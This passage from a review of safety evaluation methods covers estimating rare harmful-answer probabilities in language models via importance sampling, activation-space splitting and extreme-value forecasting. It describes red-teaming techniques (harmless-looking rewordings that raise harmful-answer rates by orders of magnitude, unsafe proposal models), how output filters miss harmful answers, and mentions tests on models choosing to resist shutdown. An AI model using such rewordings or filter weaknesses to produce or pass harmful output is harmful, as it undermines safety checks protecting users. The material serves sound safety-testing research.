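The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five open-weight models from the first section. For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the estimate with a reference based on 10,000 answers from the target. Most estimates were close to the reference. Importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

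They repeated the comparison on innocent-looking questions for two kinds of misconduct, flattering the user and inventing facts, using 20 questions for each kind and two of the models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

A saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the 3,300 times in the worked example, partly because many of the requests drew harmful answers fairly often. When the probability of a harmful answer is one in 100, plain sampling needs only 10,000 answers for a 10% error, and the proposal in the worked example would reduce that number by a factor of only 33. The weights were probably also much more uneven than in the example. If 500 samples from the proposal are only as accurate as 10,000 plain ones at a probability of one in 10,000, and the proposal gives harmful answers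 half the time, the standard deviation of the weights must be about 16 times their mean.

The reference estimates also use too few answers to check the rarest cases. With 10,000 answers and a true probability of one in 10,000, the reference estimate is zero 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a reference estimate of zero, so the remaining estimates at that probability are on average 1.6 times too high. For a true probability of one in 100,000, any reference estimate above zero is at least ten times too high. The test therefore supports the method down to probabilities of about one in 10,000, which is still far above the rates that matter at a billion queries a day.

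Judge errors remain a problem too. Importance sampling makes harmful answers common in the sample, but the weights restore all answers, including wrongly flagged ones, to their frequency under the target, so false positives can still outnumber real failures. A small sample may contain no false positives, but a single one can greatly inflate the estimate. If the proposal produces harmless answers half the time and the target almost always does, their average weight is about two. One wrongly flagged refusal among 300 samples then adds about 67 times the true probability to the estimate. A person can easily look for such mistakes by reading the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

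### Rewording the same request

The estimates took little enough compute to make the rewording experiment described in the first section practical. It covered 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests (Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biological weapons). Harmless-looking changes often shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. For a request about belittling someone because of their gender, it rose from about one in seven million to one in 700.

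The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be inflated by chance, so Angell and colleagues checked a subset of 100 requests by plain sampling, with 100 answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The high end of these ranges is therefore real, but the low end is much less certain. One original request to Phi-4 has an estimated probability of five in a trillion, which no reference could confirm. Another, to Qwen2.5-7B, has an estimate of exactly zero, although its worst rewording reaches 14%. A proposal produces very low estimates when it misses the answers that contribute most to the probability. Some rewordings also softened the stated intent, so part of the change in probability may reflect a slightly different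 request.

A few wordings account for most of the average failure rate, so a tester usually estimates that rate better by spreading a fixed number of answers over many wordings, as with the templates in the third section. Angell and colleagues then use their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries.

### Rarer events and rival methods

Both the steering and the search for settings need examples of harmful answers, which are hard to get when failures are very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing them by retraining the proposal with a method called Iterative Unalignment. It raises a score that tends to be higher when the event occurs, and penalises departures from the original model. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, on events as rare as one in a billion, such as a particular word appearing in a short text.

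For these events, the model's own token probabilities give an accurate reference. When the events had probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token texts, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed 92 million. With training the proposal included, the reduction was still about 950-fold. But the probability of the chosen word, which the model computes at every step, is an unusually good guide for training. Harmfulness has no equally direct signal, so the result shows that the sampling can work for events this rare, but not that it will work for harmful answers.

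*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not use an unsafe model. The method repeatedly alters parts of a text and tends to keep changes that raise a score. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own events, it found none of the events rarer than about one in 100,000.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the next-token scores of a model and a less safe version of it in varying proportions. They measure compliance rates in the blends that comply often and extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their importance sampling used an unsafe model without any of the tuning Angell and colleagues recommend. The test also measured only how well each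 method identified prompts that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries, so a method could do well by ranking prompts correctly even if its probabilities were wrong.

### Adding the filter

Extending the estimator to a pipeline takes one more factor. Let s(y) be 1 if the filter releases the answer and 0 if it blocks it. Then

estimate = [w(y₁) × h(y₁) × s(y₁) + … + w(y_N) × h(y_N) × s(y_N)] ÷ N

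The estimate is unbiased for the pipeline's elicitation probability, by the same argument as before. The weights depend only on the two models, so the tester needs nothing from the filter except its verdicts.

The proposal makes harmful answers common but doesn't make each one more likely to pass the filter. In the worked example, about 150 of the 300 samples are harmful. If the filter stops 99.9% of harmful answers, the expected number that pass is 0.15. The chance that none pass is (1 − 0.0005)³⁰⁰, or 86%, and in that case the estimate is zero. If the filter misses the same share of the target's harmful answers, the true probability is one in 10 million. A single harmful answer of average weight that passed the filter would put the estimate at nearly seven times the true value.

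| Event | Probability | Samples for 10% error, plain sampling | Samples for 10% error, unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 300 |
| Harmful answer that passes the filter | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 400,000 |

The last figure assumes that the weights of harmful answers that pass the filter are no more uneven than those of the other harmful answers, but they could be much more uneven. A steered model may write blunt harmful answers that the filter easily recognises, while the target's rare failures are hedged or partial and more likely to pass. Suppose the filter in the two-answer example blocks A and releases B. The pipeline then fails on 8 in 100,000 answers, but 97% of tests with 300 samples give an estimate of zero.

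Even if no sample gets past the filter, the harmful ones can be used to measure the filter's miss rate separately, which the third section found to be the main obstacle to testing the parts of a pipeline one by one. The miss rate on the target's harmful answers is the weighted share of harmful samples that pass. With weights as uneven as in the worked example, 150 harmful samples are equivalent to about 75 equally weighted ones. If the filter blocks them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 4% on the miss rate, and so about four in a million on the pipeline's probability of releasing a harmful answer. The bound on the pipeline's probability is 40 times the true value, and it holds only if the proposal covers the answers that the filter tends to miss.

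Pooling requests helps more. With 300 samples for each of the 313 requests, the tester would have about 47,000 harmful answers and could expect about 47 survivors. If every request had the same probability, the tester could estimate their average failure rate to within about 21%. Real probabilities differ by orders of magnitude, so a few requests would dominate the average and the error would be larger.

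### Proposals aimed at both events

A proposal designed for the pipeline would favour answers that are both harmful and released. If half its answers met both conditions, with weights as even as before, 300 samples would again be enough. To tune such a proposal with the cross-entropy method, the tester would count only answers that met both conditions, which would leave almost no examples to learn from.

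Owen describes a standard method for handling events defined by a score crossing a threshold. It starts with an easier threshold that a fair share of samples meet, tunes the proposal to those samples, and then tightens the threshold in stages. Developers could in principle do the same with a filter's score in their own tests. Three stages that each keep a tenth of the harmful answers would reach the 0.1% that pass the filter.

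Yang and colleagues point out that a training signal that is too broad only wastes samples, whereas one that is too narrow leaves out part of the event and can ruin the estimate. An unsafe model that ignores the filter is broad and wastes samples. A proposal that has learned one weakness of the filter may hardly ever write answers that exploit another, and the estimate will usually be too low. Such a proposal would also be dangerous to keep, since it would write harmful text that the filter fails to stop.

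Yang and colleagues' tests with several words at once are the closest measurements of joint events. When three words had to appear in any order, an event with a probability of about four in a million, the estimate took 4,096 samples, 196 times fewer than plain sampling. When the words had to appear in a fixed order, an event with a probability of about six in a million, it took 512 samples, 1,020 times fewer. The any-order event can happen in more ways, and the proposal has to cover them all. Harmful answers that pass a filter can presumably take many more forms than three words in ten tokens.

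### Access to the model, and the missing test

Computing the importance weights requires the probability of every sampled token under both models, and steering requires the target model's parameters. The developer of a commercial model has access to these probabilities and parameters, but an outside tester who sees only finished answers does not. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to handle because the importance weight must include every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the answer. Angell and colleagues give formulas for this case and for conversations with a simulated user, but they did not test either.

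As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply importance sampling to a model and its output filter together. Pernice and Aranguri suggest using their extrapolation on whole evaluation pipelines, which would need only a pass or fail for each output, but they haven't tried it. Even their least safe blend would produce few answers that get past a good filter, and the trend might bend if the filter's miss rate changed from one blend to the next.

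The nearest published work is *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often a population of users, a small fraction of them attackers, would get a model to break its rules. It uses the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built to recognise harmful text, to measure how close a conversation is to a violation, but does not use the guard model to block anything. *SCARCE* computes its estimate from a chain of increasingly rare intermediate events instead of from reweighted samples.

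## Estimating very small probabilities from the model's internal activations

Importance sampling works only if the proposal model can produce examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask whether a tester can use the model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate the probability of an output without seeing it. Their results are now out of date, but later work still uses their task.

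### A task with known answers

The tester starts with a model, a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and a yes-or-no property of the output, and has to estimate the chance that a random input gives an output with that property. In the previous section, the query was fixed and the model's answer varied. Here the input varies, and the model always picks the token with the highest logit (the raw score it gives each token in its vocabulary). The property is that this token is a particular target token.

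Wu and Hilton used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. Their inputs were eight kinds of random text, 21 to 34 tokens long, such as hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. They drew nearly all the tokens independently, so most of the texts make no sense. To find the true probabilities of different output tokens, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

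### Searching for inputs or recombining activations

Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the target token. One raises the probability of each input token that tends to increase the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that increase the logit. Both then use importance weighting to correct for the search.

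Quadratic logit decomposition needs no such inputs. It uses the model's last activation vector, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes all its logits.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation vector for each.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, a step called whitening.
3. Find the shortest move from the average activation that would make the target token win. Split each vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
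4. Pair every a with every b, and compute the share of these n² artificial vectors for which the target token wins.

Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is that large for one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have a large a and ten have a large b, but probably none has both. Pairing every a with every b gives 100 million artificial vectors, about 100 of which make the target win, so the estimated probability is one in a million. This estimate is correct if a and b are independent.

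The saving also depends on both parts mattering about equally. In an idealised case where they do, estimating the probability p of an event takes roughly 1/√p inputs, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If b matters twice as much as a, the same estimate takes about 100,000. If only one part matters, the method is no better than plain sampling.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, searching was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition. They scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate and is zero for a perfect estimate. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the better search method, 2.16 for quadratic logit decomposition, and 2.62 for the best single guess applied to every token. Estimates that were all too high by a factor of 11, 23 and 36 respectively would have had the same losses. Searching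 was also more accurate on the smaller models. Giving quadratic logit decomposition far more inputs improved it, but it levelled off at a worse score than the search methods, so the assumption of independence was limiting its accuracy.

Before computing these scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They did this because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the search methods often returned zero. The adjustment improved the scores, but no tester could make it in practice.

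They remained interested in activations because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the model's output as random.

### A one-in-a-million event in six steps

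Multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s, estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that shows how close each sample came to the event. For a target token, the score can be its logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the event occurs when this score reaches zero. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the method could work as follows.

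1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and compute the margin for each.
2. Take the margin that the best 100 inputs reach as the first level, and discard the other 900 inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Make a series of small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that takes the margin below the level, and accept the others with a probability that keeps the sample representative of the original distribution.
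5. Set a new level from the best 100 of these inputs and repeat.

Each level multiplies the estimate by one tenth. If the margin reaches zero at the sixth level, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Without the random changes, the sample would soon consist of copies of a few inputs.

Under ideal conditions, each step has a squared relative error of 9/N for a sample of N inputs, and the squared errors of six steps add up to about 54/N. Reducing the overall relative error to 10% therefore requires N = 5,400. If each copy undergoes 100 changes per level, the model has to run about 2.7 million times, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

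In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied splitting to neural networks. They first tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about three minutes and missed eight. They then estimated how often random changes to an image's pixels would change the label an image classifier gives it. The results agreed with plain sampling wherever the event was common enough to check.

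Webb and colleagues caution that the method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary. An attacker needs only one bad input, and splitting can miss that input if random changes would almost never produce it.

### Splitting in activation space

Searches over text often fail, partly because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, and replacing a single token can alter the margin a great deal. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that Wu and Hilton's search methods often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so the methods' estimates were exactly zero. According to Yang and colleagues, Dorman and Gillman's text-altering method fails on rare events for a similar reason, because local changes seldom lead to isolated groups of suitable texts.

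Parulekar and Liu therefore apply splitting to the activation vector instead of the text. They record the activations for 65,536 random inputs, whiten them, and fit a probability distribution to them. The method then copies and perturbs 2,000 vectors at each level. It moves every vector 900 times in small steps that drift towards activations typical under the fitted distribution. Computing the margin requires running only the last step of the model.

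Quadratic logit decomposition goes wrong because whitening removes correlation but not all dependence. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, particularly in their extreme values, which are common in language models' activations. For example, an input that pushes the activation strongly towards the target token may also push it towards rival tokens. Pairing that push with the remainder of a less extreme input removes the push towards the rivals and creates a success that no real input would produce. Dependence could also make the estimates too low, but in these tests they were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

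Splitting still assumes independence, because the fitted distribution treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent. The distribution also assumes a particular tail thickness, which determines how often extreme values occur. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 11 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low under a normal distribution, which has thin tails. That number fell to one with the thicker tails that Parulekar and Liu chose for their main tests, and to zero with even thicker tails.

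### Scoring an estimate of zero

To compare methods without first adjusting their estimates, Parulekar and Liu needed a score that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate g, their loss is

loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p) ÷ (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = g

The integral runs from the true probability to the estimate and adds up the distance from the true probability, with more weight on values near zero. The small constant ε keeps that weight finite. The factor in front gives a tenfold error about the same loss whether the event's probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting their true average estimate of p.

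The exponent α sets the relative cost of estimates that are too low. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss except for ε. Ignoring ε, the formula gives these costs:

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
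| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

At α = 2, the rule penalises an estimate that is 1,000 times too high less than one that is 10 times too low. A safety team may want this because underestimates can leave a real danger unnoticed, but the rule strongly favours methods that tend to overestimate.

### Why the best method depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They also fixed a bug in the public code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results. These are the average losses, with the better of the two search methods in each row:

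| Layers | α | Search | Quadratic logit decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Both activation methods now beat searching, the reverse of the 2024 result. The size of the gap depends partly on ε, which determines the penalty for estimating zero. At α = 1.5, for instance, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000.

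Splitting is the best method when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although it does no better than tie with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. That tie is due to the hexadecimal inputs, without which the average losses would be 19 for splitting and 52 for quadratic logit decomposition. When underestimates are penalized more, quadratic logit decomposition performs best on all three models because it tends to overestimate.

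The true probabilities are also uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured probability a relative standard error of 48%. But splitting also had the lower loss at α = 1.5 for tokens that appeared 50 to 199 times, so this noise does not explain its advantage. For tokens more common than about one in two million, quadratic logit decomposition did better on the two larger models. It also took only about a second per token on the two-layer model, while splitting took nearly seven minutes.

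None of these methods is accurate enough to rely on for a single token. In repeated runs, the error of splitting varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000. Repeated runs for the same token gave nearly the same estimate because they all used the same fitted distribution, so agreement between runs does not show that an estimate is accurate.

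The results look weaker still when compared with a constant guess, a comparison Parulekar and Liu leave out. Someone who answered "one in ten million" for every token would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, so their loss at α = 1.5 would be at most 16.2, below every average in the table for that α. At α = 2, the best constant in Wu and Hilton's tests had an average loss of about 2.5, also lower than any method's average here. Choosing such a constant requires knowing the range of the true probabilities in advance, and a few severe underestimates probably account for much of the methods' averages. Still, the search methods and quadratic logit decomposition beat a constant in 2024 only after the adjustment that used true probabilities. Their raw estimates give some information about which tokens are rarer than others, but they are poor guides to the actual probabilities.

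A stricter penalty on underestimates does not solve this problem. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. At α = 3, without their optional extra weight for rarer events, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, while the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about 40. Answering "100%" for every event would therefore score very well. If a safety team only wants to avoid underestimates, it can use an upper bound from plain counting, which comes with a stated confidence level.

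### From single tokens to harmful answers

Single tokens are convenient for testing but are not a realistic danger because, as Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. A harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long and can be written in many ways. The model also samples each token at random, so each new activation depends on the tokens sampled before it, and a distribution fitted to one activation vector does not describe that process.

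Splitting also needs a score that shows how close a harmless answer came to being harmful. Yang and colleagues consider the ideal score for a partly written answer, which is the chance that it will end up harmful. Before the first token, that chance is the probability the tester wants to estimate. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. Training another model to predict the score would require examples of the rare event. A harmfulness classifier could provide a rough score, but if it rated some kind of harmful answer as harmless until the last sentence, splitting would discard most such answers early and usually give an estimate that is too low.

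The task fits the output filter better than the model. Some guard models give their verdict as a single token, so a miss occurs when the filter outputs the token for "safe" on a harmful answer. A developer could record the filter's activations on many harmful answers and apply splitting to the margin between the two verdicts. But a perturbed activation comes with no text, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that some of the activations their method finds may not correspond to any possible input. For a filter, moving an activation towards "safe" may turn it into the activation of a harmless answer, which the filter would be right to release. A judge can't tell whether this has happened without a text to read. Neither study tested a filter.

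Checking the estimates would also be hard. At Broadwater's prices, measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by plain sampling would cost about $8 million for a single query. Yang and colleagues call constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable "an entire research topic of its own", so they tested their method on simpler events.

Importance sampling is much closer to practical use, because Angell and colleagues tested it on whole harmful answers. The activation methods have estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, but only for single tokens in models with at most four layers.

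## Extrapolating to rarer queries with extreme value statistics

Importance sampling can estimate how likely a given query is to draw a harmful answer, but only if the tester has that query. A service that handles billions of queries will receive some that are far more dangerous than any in its test set. Testers can use extreme value statistics to forecast how dangerous the worst of them will be. Engineers use the same method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

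### How the largest values behave

Suppose someone draws n values independently from one distribution and keeps the largest. That value tends to rise with n, so statisticians shift and rescale it to keep it in a steady range. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution as n grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families:

- Fréchet, for tails that shrink like a power of the value, as the distribution of wealth does.
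- Gumbel, for many tails that shrink faster than any power, including those of the normal, exponential and log-normal distributions.
- Weibull, for values with an upper limit, such as numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

A second theorem concerns every value above a high threshold u, so it makes use of more of the data. For the same broad class of distributions, the amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

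P(value > u + y, given that it is above u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly very large values become rare. A positive ξ corresponds to the Fréchet family and a negative ξ to the Weibull family, in which no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. At ξ = 0, the Gumbel case, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), so each equal increase in y reduces the probability by the same factor.

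Both theorems describe a limit. They don't tell a tester how high the threshold must be before the formula is accurate.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case and make their forecast in five steps.

1. Draw m test queries from the population that the service will face, and estimate each query's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.6.
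3. Rank the scores. About i/m of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest in the test.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

Let Q be the score in the last step. Since S(Q) = 1/n,

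−ln n = aQ + b, so Q = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b instead of +b, which contradicts the previous line of their derivation. In the example below, the printed version would give a forecast of 99%, while the correct one gives 5%, so the −b is presumably a misprint and not what they used.

By the definition of the score, −ln p = exp(−ψ). Substituting Q for ψ gives

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c), where c = −1/a and C = exp(b/a)

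This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, 10^(−c).

Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel case with an analogy. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that it might follow a similar line. They offer this as intuition, and their evidence for the method comes from experiments.

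### A worked forecast

Suppose that the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so making queries ten times rarer multiplies −ln p by 0.75. One-in-a-million queries are a thousand times rarer than the top 0.1%, so −ln p is 6.91 × 0.75³ = 2.91, which gives a probability of about 0.05. One-in-a-billion queries are a million times rarer than the top 0.1%, so −ln p is 6.91 × 0.75⁶ = 1.23, and the probability is about 0.29.

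If the top 0.1% had reached only 0.0005, the factor would be 0.825 instead of 0.75. The forecasts would fall to about 0.014 for the worst in a million and 0.09 for the worst in a billion. Halving one measured value divides the first forecast by about four and the second by about three.

Other quantities can be more or less sensitive to the choice of line. Under the first line, about one query in 100 billion has an elicitation probability above 50%. Under the second, it is about one in 3 quadrillion, a 30,000-fold difference. The average failure rate changes much less. The top 1% of queries would produce about 5.5 harmful answers per million queries under the first line and 2.8 under the second. Under the first line, only about 1% of those failures come from queries rarer than one in a million, and aggregate risk over a million queries would exceed 99%, although even the worst query would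 probably draw a harmful answer only about one time in 20.

The shape parameter matters just as much. These forecasts use tails that all pass through the original two measurements:

| Shape ξ | Worst in a million | Worst in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| 0 (straight line) | 0.054 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

With a shape of −0.1, no query could have an elicitation probability above about 10%. When the shape is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. With ten values, the standard error is about 0.3, three times the difference in shape between neighbouring rows. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 values.

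Even knowing that the scores belong to the Gumbel family would not justify extrapolating along a straight line, because normally distributed scores also belong to that family and the logarithm of their tail curves downward. A normal distribution fitted to the same two measurements would give 0.025 for the worst in a million and 0.10 for the worst in a billion.

### How the forecasts compared with larger samples

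In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They split the queries into small test sets and larger deployment sets, made a forecast from each test set, and compared it with the result in the deployment set.

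The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. The baseline therefore depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the straight line depends only on the ten worst. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast quantity | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
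|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The method is therefore often useful but occasionally very wrong, which the average alone doesn't show.

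Larger test sets helped the line much more than the baseline. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the line's average error fell from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline's stayed near 2.4. With 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the baseline was slightly better, possibly because the top ten scores out of 100 are not far enough into the tail.

For the second quantity, the researchers counted a query if the probability of a key word in the harmful answer, given the words before it, exceeded a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. They made a forecast only when such queries were too rare to expect one in the test set. The baseline was off by a factor of about 4,500 on average, because a modest error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in how often values exceed a fixed threshold.

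To forecast aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, from the measured distribution for ordinary queries and from the fitted line for rare ones. They drew up to 500,000 queries per deployment, with repetition, from the 100,000 available, so even the largest deployments could not include a query rarer than those in that pool.

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if its forecasts are too low 50% of the time. However, their forecast is the level that one query in n exceeds on average, and the worst of n queries exceeds that level 63% of the time. A perfectly fitted line would therefore give forecasts that are too low in 63% of cases, so their method overestimates risk more than a comparison with 50% suggests. Overestimating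 risk is safer than underestimating it, but the overestimate isn't a dependable safety margin.

The method also worked on a different kind of behaviour. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job) and asked it two-choice questions on topics such as resisting a shutdown. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The errors were larger, 0.19 for the method and 0.28 for the baseline, when no test prompt had made the undesirable choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would need a forecast. When the researchers averaged the answers over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

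A practical trial used the forecasts to choose between spending a red-teaming budget on a cheap model that writes many attacks and spending it on an expensive one that writes fewer. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

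### The costlier check by repeated sampling

Most of these results use the probability of one fixed sentence or word. To check a more realistic measure, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 if harmful answers were scarce, and counted those containing a key word. Sampling so many answers limited them to 10,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to make forecasts for 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

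The highest scores again lay close to a line in many but not all cases. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test gave an error of 0.47. When the worst test query was below 50% and the worst deployment query was above it, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report how often the forecast exceeded 50% when the worst deployment query did not.

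Part of the improvement comes from the probabilities being much higher than in the main experiments, since a forecast cannot overshoot a true value of 50% by more than a factor of two. The extrapolation was also shorter, by a factor of 100 at most.

Sampling noise can also distort the forecast. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%. With 100 answers each, most would show zero, one or two harmful answers, but the highest count would probably be five or six. The measured probabilities would have a tail although the true ones are identical, and a line fitted to the top ten would forecast still worse queries in a larger sample. Measuring a larger sample the same way would seem to confirm the forecast, because its maximum would be inflated too. A tester can avoid this by drawing fresh answers to the highest-scoring queries before fitting the line. Importance sampling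 gives more precise estimates for the same number of answers, but a few badly wrong estimates among the top ten would still distort the line.

### How uncertain the line is

Jones and colleagues give no error bars with their forecasts and list them as future work. If the tail is exactly straight, the error bars are easy to compute. Multiplying the gap between the highest and second-highest scores by one, the next gap by two, and so on gives independent draws from a single exponential distribution, whose mean determines the slope. Ten scores provide nine such gaps, so even the best estimate of how fast scores rise has a relative standard error of about a third.

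Suppose the estimate in the worked example comes from the ten highest of 1,000 scores. Reducing the rise by a third, which is about one standard error, gives almost exactly the second set of forecasts, 0.014 and 0.09. The 95% interval is 0.8% to 48% for the worst query in a million and 5% to 89% for the worst in a billion.

These intervals cover only the error in the slope, but the worst query in any particular million also varies by chance. Even if the line in the example were known exactly, the worst of a million queries would have an elicitation probability between 3% and 16% in 95% of cases.

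Jones and colleagues found direct evidence of this noise. Averaging forecasts from many random test sets reduced the forecast error for the share of queries above a set probability from 0.80 to 0.38. A developer with only one test set cannot do this averaging.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse the method's errors in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They considered a perfectly straight tail and used ten of 44 test scores to forecast the worst of 891 queries. The root-mean-square error was equivalent to getting the number of queries wrong by a factor of about 25, which is more than the factor of 20 over which they extended the line.

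The forecasts were also too high on average, as if the deployment had about 2.7 times as many queries. This bias has two sources. The usual formula for the rarity of each score, i/(m + 1), tends to make the highest scores look more common than they are. Fitting the logarithm of the share against the score, and then solving for the score, also makes the forecast rise faster than fitting the score directly would. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias for a straight tail, but most of the random error remains.

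### Choosing how many scores to use

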